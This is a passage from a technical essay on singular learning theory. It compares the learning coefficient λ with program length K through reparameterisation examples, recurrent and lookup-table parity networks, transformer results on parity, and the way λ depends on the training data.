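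Cubing lowers λ only when the correct weight is zero. If the correct weight is 1/8, for example, then u = 1/2, u³ is approximately linear near that point, and λ is 1/2 in both models.

A formula given by Lau and colleagues identifies the cause. If the loss behaves like u^(2k), and the prior density, including any stretching of volume, behaves like u^h, then

λ = (h + 1)/(2k)

Here k = 3. A uniform prior over u has h = 0, which gives λ = 1/6. The original uniform prior over w, rewritten in terms of u, has h = 2, because a small step in u covers a distance in w proportional to u². This gives λ = 3/6 = 1/2, as before. So λ fell because the prior changed. A uniform prior over u concentrates probability near w = 0, where its density in terms of w is infinite. Aoyagi notes that λ doesn't depend on the prior where the density is smooth and positive, but that result doesn't cover an infinite density.

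Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants, so it can change the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. Cubing has no smooth inverse because the cube root has infinite slope at zero. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives a similar rule for analytic changes of variables, with the volume factor included in the prior.

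Some changes that add parameters also preserve λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) covers maps whose Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, is surjective, so small changes to the new parameters can produce every small change in the old ones. Replacing w with a + b meets this condition, but replacing it with ab doesn't when a = b = 0, where m rises from 1 to 2, although λ happens to stay at 1/2.

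Rescaling ReLU units is smooth in both directions, so all rescaled copies of a solution have the same λ. Their curvatures can differ greatly, and Lau and colleagues point out that this has undermined curvature-based measures of complexity.

Program length K is stable under a different set of changes than λ is. A short program can cube a number or take its cube root, so switching between w and u changes K by at most a constant. If w = u^k for an odd k, the weight contributes 1/(2k) to λ, which we can make as small as we like by increasing k. The translator argument for K therefore has no counterpart for λ that covers every short, reversible recoding.

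A similar recoding breaks the guarantee from λ to K, even at a fixed precision. Suppose a model stores a table of 1,000 bits, with one weight per bit, and every entry appears in the data. λ is 500 for every table. Now pass each weight through the function

φ(u) = u − sin(2πu)/(2π)

The function φ always increases and leaves whole numbers unchanged. Near a whole number, the error in each entry is roughly proportional to the cube of the distance from that number, so λ falls to about 167. Applying φ six times raises the power from 3 to 729. λ then falls to about 0.7 for every table of bits, although almost every such table needs a program of about 1,000 bits. With longer tables and more applications of φ, λ stays below 1 while K grows without limit. The model's formula is short and contains none of the tables.

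The missing information is again in the constant term of the free energy. Applying φ repeatedly approximately rounds each weight to the nearest whole number. If weights range from −1/2 to 3/2, half of that range rounds to 0 and half to 1, so choosing the right half takes one bit per entry at any tolerance.

Ordinary networks can have both kinds of flatness. If a recurrent network multiplies its state by the same weight u at each of three steps, the total factor is u³. When the correct output is zero, λ is 1/6, whereas with a separate weight at each step, λ is 1/2 and m is 3. Some training methods round the weights before using them so that the finished network can run at low precision. Small changes to the underlying weights then usually have no effect, and λ is zero whatever the network has learned.

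### Parity with and without a loop

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute it by flipping a single stored bit whenever it reads a 1. The program is a few dozen bits long and works for strings of any length.

A small recurrent network can do the same. It starts with h = 0 and updates h after reading each bit x:

h ← αh + βx + γhx + δ

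With α = β = 1, γ = −2 and δ = 0, h stays the same when x = 0 and becomes 1 − h when x = 1. Suppose every string of length N is equally likely and the loss is the squared error of the final h. For every N ≥ 2, small changes to the four weights have linearly independent effects on the outputs, so λ = 4/2 = 2.

If each step instead has its own four weights, the network has 4N weights and no loop. The weights can rescale and shift h between any two consecutive steps and undo this at the next step, which gives 2(N − 1) free directions. At the first step h is zero, so the two weights that multiply h are also free. This leaves 2N effective parameters, so λ = N.

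A lookup table with one weight for each possible string has no free directions, so its λ is half the number of strings.

| String length | λ, shared weights | λ, separate weights | λ, lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 524,288 |
| 40 | 2 | 40 | about 550 billion |

The last two columns show that a low K does not guarantee a low λ in those architectures. The table architecture is deliberately poor, but many ordinary networks have separate weights in each layer, and their λ grows with the number of steps the program repeats, as Bushnaq expected for networks without recurrence.

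Pseudorandom tables are an even harder case, because a secure generator with a 1,000-bit program can produce a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. In the lookup table, λ is 500,000 for both this output and a truly random table. An architecture that runs stored programs could hold the generator itself, with a λ that depends on those 1,000 bits. But training would be unlikely to find it, because secure generators are designed to be infeasible to recover from their output.

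For some architectures, no setting of the weights computes parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves this for one-layer transformers when the input is long enough. On average, the output of such a transformer changes for at most √n of the n possible single-bit flips of its input, up to logarithmic factors, while parity changes for all n. Because no setting computes parity exactly, parity has no λ in that architecture to compare with K. The same paper constructs a four-layer transformer that does compute parity.

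*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that arbitrarily small changes to the weights of a transformer that computes parity cause a high loss on sufficiently long inputs. The minimum becomes sharper as inputs get longer. Sharpness describes how steeply the loss rises, and doesn't determine the exponent λ at any fixed input length.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study volume in parameter space instead. They count the input strings for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, but they prove that almost every transformer has many once the input is long enough. So almost every setting of the weights fails on parity for long enough inputs if the network must always answer with at least a fixed margin of confidence.

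The same theorem rules out an even simpler function, which outputs only the first bit of a string, because flipping that bit always changes the answer. It doesn't rule out majority, which outputs whether a string contains more 1s than 0s, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies a positive volume at all lengths. If so, majority would have more volume than the first-bit function on long enough strings, although its program is longer. This reversal would occur in ordinary transformers, but perhaps only on extremely long strings. In experiments at moderate lengths, transformers learned both functions reliably and failed on parity.

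### The same program on different inputs

The recurrent parity network also shows that λ depends on the data. If the data contains only strings of zeros, β and γ have no effect, because they multiply x. The final h is zero whenever δ = 0, whatever the value of α. That is one constraint, so λ = 1/2.

If the strings contain at most one 1, h is still zero when the 1 arrives. The weight γ matters only when h and x are both nonzero, so it can take any value, while the other three weights need exact values. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) cites a theorem of Watanabe's that λ is at most d₁/2 if fixing d₁ parameters makes the loss zero whatever the others are. Here d₁ is 3, and λ equals the bound of 3/2.

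| Strings in the data | Weights that need exact values | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Only zeros | δ | 1/2 |
| At most one 1 | α, β, δ | 3/2 |
| All strings | α, β, γ, δ | 2 |

The weights, the function they compute and its shortest program are the same in every row.

These free weights can break the guarantee that a small λ implies a small K, as silent ReLU units did. If a linear model has d random weights but every input except the first is always zero, λ is 1/2 for every d, while the shortest program for the whole function grows in proportion to d. The guarantee holds again if the program only has to be correct on inputs like those in the data, but a small K still doesn't guarantee a small λ. A model that adds d independently varying inputs has λ = d/2, although a short loop can add any number of inputs.

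With a finite set of possible inputs, changing their frequencies does not change the exponent λ, provided no frequency falls to zero, because the excess loss is only multiplied by a factor between two positive constants. If only one string in a million contains two or more 1s, λ is still 2 for the parity network. But an estimate based on 10,000 samples would probably be close to 3/2, because errors in γ would barely affect the average loss.

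This dependence is common in ordinary networks. In a set of scanned digits, some border pixels may be black in every image. If black is coded as zero, the first-layer weights attached to those pixels do not affect the loss. If a researcher adds images in which the digits touch the border, those weights begin to affect the loss, and the λ of the same trained network can rise without further training.
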